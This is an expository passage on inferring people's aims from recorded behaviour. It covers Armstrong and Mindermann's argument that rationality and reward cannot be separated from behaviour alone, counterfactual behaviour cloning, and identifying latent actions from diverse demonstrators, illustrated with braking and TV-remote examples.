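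4. If $(p, R)$ fits, so does the pair with both signs reversed, in which the person wants the opposite and plans as badly as possible. Its description is only slightly longer, so simplicity can't separate an aim from its opposite.

More recordings can't help the learner choose between reward functions, because it already has a complete description of what the person would do. Whatever policy the learner follows, its regret is at least half the greatest possible under some reward function that fits the behaviour.

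The weaker part of Armstrong and Mindermann's argument is their claim that the sensible explanation is more complicated than the silly ones in the third step, which they support with reasons but don't prove. A sensible account of a person has to include the exact strength of every bias, such as why an irrelevant number influences what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. Simplicity also depends on the language used to write the description, and they have to assume a reasonable one. But someone who rejects the claim about complexity still has to deal with the reversed signs.

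People do infer each other's aims all the time, and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observing behaviour, and call these *normative assumptions*. The carmaker can safely assume that drivers don't want to skid, which rules out the third explanation of gentle braking. It still has to choose between the first two, which lead to very different emergency-braking systems.

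Asking the driver would help, but an answer is also behaviour, and to use it the learner has to assume that drivers know their aims and report them honestly. This assumption is often reasonable, although Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's accounts of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

Another reply is that mistakes can be informative. Suppose one route is better than another by either 1 or 2 units of reward. A perfectly rational driver always takes the better route, so the choice doesn't reveal how much better it is. A driver whose odds of taking the better route are $e^{d}$ to 1, where $d$ is the difference in reward, takes it 73% of the time when the difference is 1 and 88% when it is 2. *Human irrationality* (2021) shows more generally that irrational behaviour can carry extra information about a person's reward function. However, the learner has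 to know what form the irrationality takes, and this reply doesn't show how to learn that from the recordings. A learner that wrongly assumes people are rational can end up with a worse estimate than it had before seeing any behaviour.

Armstrong adds in a follow-up essay, *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, that when two theories make identical predictions, no evidence can change their relative probability. This is harmless if the learner only has to predict or copy the driver, but helping the driver requires knowing whether they would welcome a faster stop.

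In *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, Sagheb and Losey (2025) assume that all the demonstrations are attempts at one simple, consistent policy, and that each recorded action is the intended action plus an error. During training, the learner may replace a recorded action with any other within a distance $\Delta$ of it, choosing replacements that make the policy more consistent. A robot can then learn to hit an air-hockey puck every time, although its teachers sometimes missed.

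The designer still has to choose $\Delta$. A larger value gives a simpler policy that may depart further from the demonstrations. The method also assumes that variation is error, so it can remove random slips but not a habit. If every teacher hits the puck 2 centimetres off-centre, the most consistent policy will too. Sagheb and Losey point out a similar weakness in an earlier method, which copies the most common behaviour and so fails when the majority is wrong.

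### What differences between demonstrators can reveal

Differences between demonstrators can be useful even when the learner isn't meant to copy any of them. In *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity*, Schur (2026) considers recordings that don't log actions, such as ordinary videos. In a video of a television that keeps changing channel, a viewer may be using a remote control or the set may be faulty. Schur proves that a learner generally can't distinguish these explanations using recordings of a single viewer, however long.

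Recordings of several viewers can, if the learner knows who was watching. Let $e$ be the viewer, $o$ what is on the screen and $o'$ what appears next. Then

$$p(o' \mid o, e) = \sum_a p(o' \mid o, a)\,\pi_e(a \mid o)$$

Each action has the same effect for everyone, and only the viewers' habits $\pi_e$ differ. Suppose the channel changes 5% of the time for a viewer who never presses the button, 95% of the time for one who always presses it, and 50% of the time for a third. Then the channel changes 5% of the time without a press and 95% of the time with one, so the third viewer presses the button half the time.

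The learner has to infer all this without seeing any button presses. Schur proves that it can do so by choosing the explanation in which the actions' effects differ as little as the data allow. The main conditions are these:

- The learner knows how many actions there are, and there are at least as many demonstrators as actions.
- The actions have distinguishable effects.
- The demonstrators' habits differ enough. With only two actions, someone must always take one and someone else must always take the other.
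- Who the demonstrator is affects what happens next only through the action.

Even then, the learner can infer only that two actions have these effects, and it needs a few labelled examples to identify which one is pressing the button. If the third viewer were the only one who pressed it, the learner would underestimate the button's effect.

The last condition in the list could easily fail for the carmaker. If cautious drivers tend to own newer cars with better brakes, their stops differ from other people's partly because of the brakes, and the learner would attribute that difference to the drivers. Having everyone drive the same model would help.

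However varied the demonstrators are, the recordings still contain no examples of an action that none of them takes. This method also does not recover anyone's aims. It can reveal what each person did and what their actions caused, but Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies even to a learner that already knows both.
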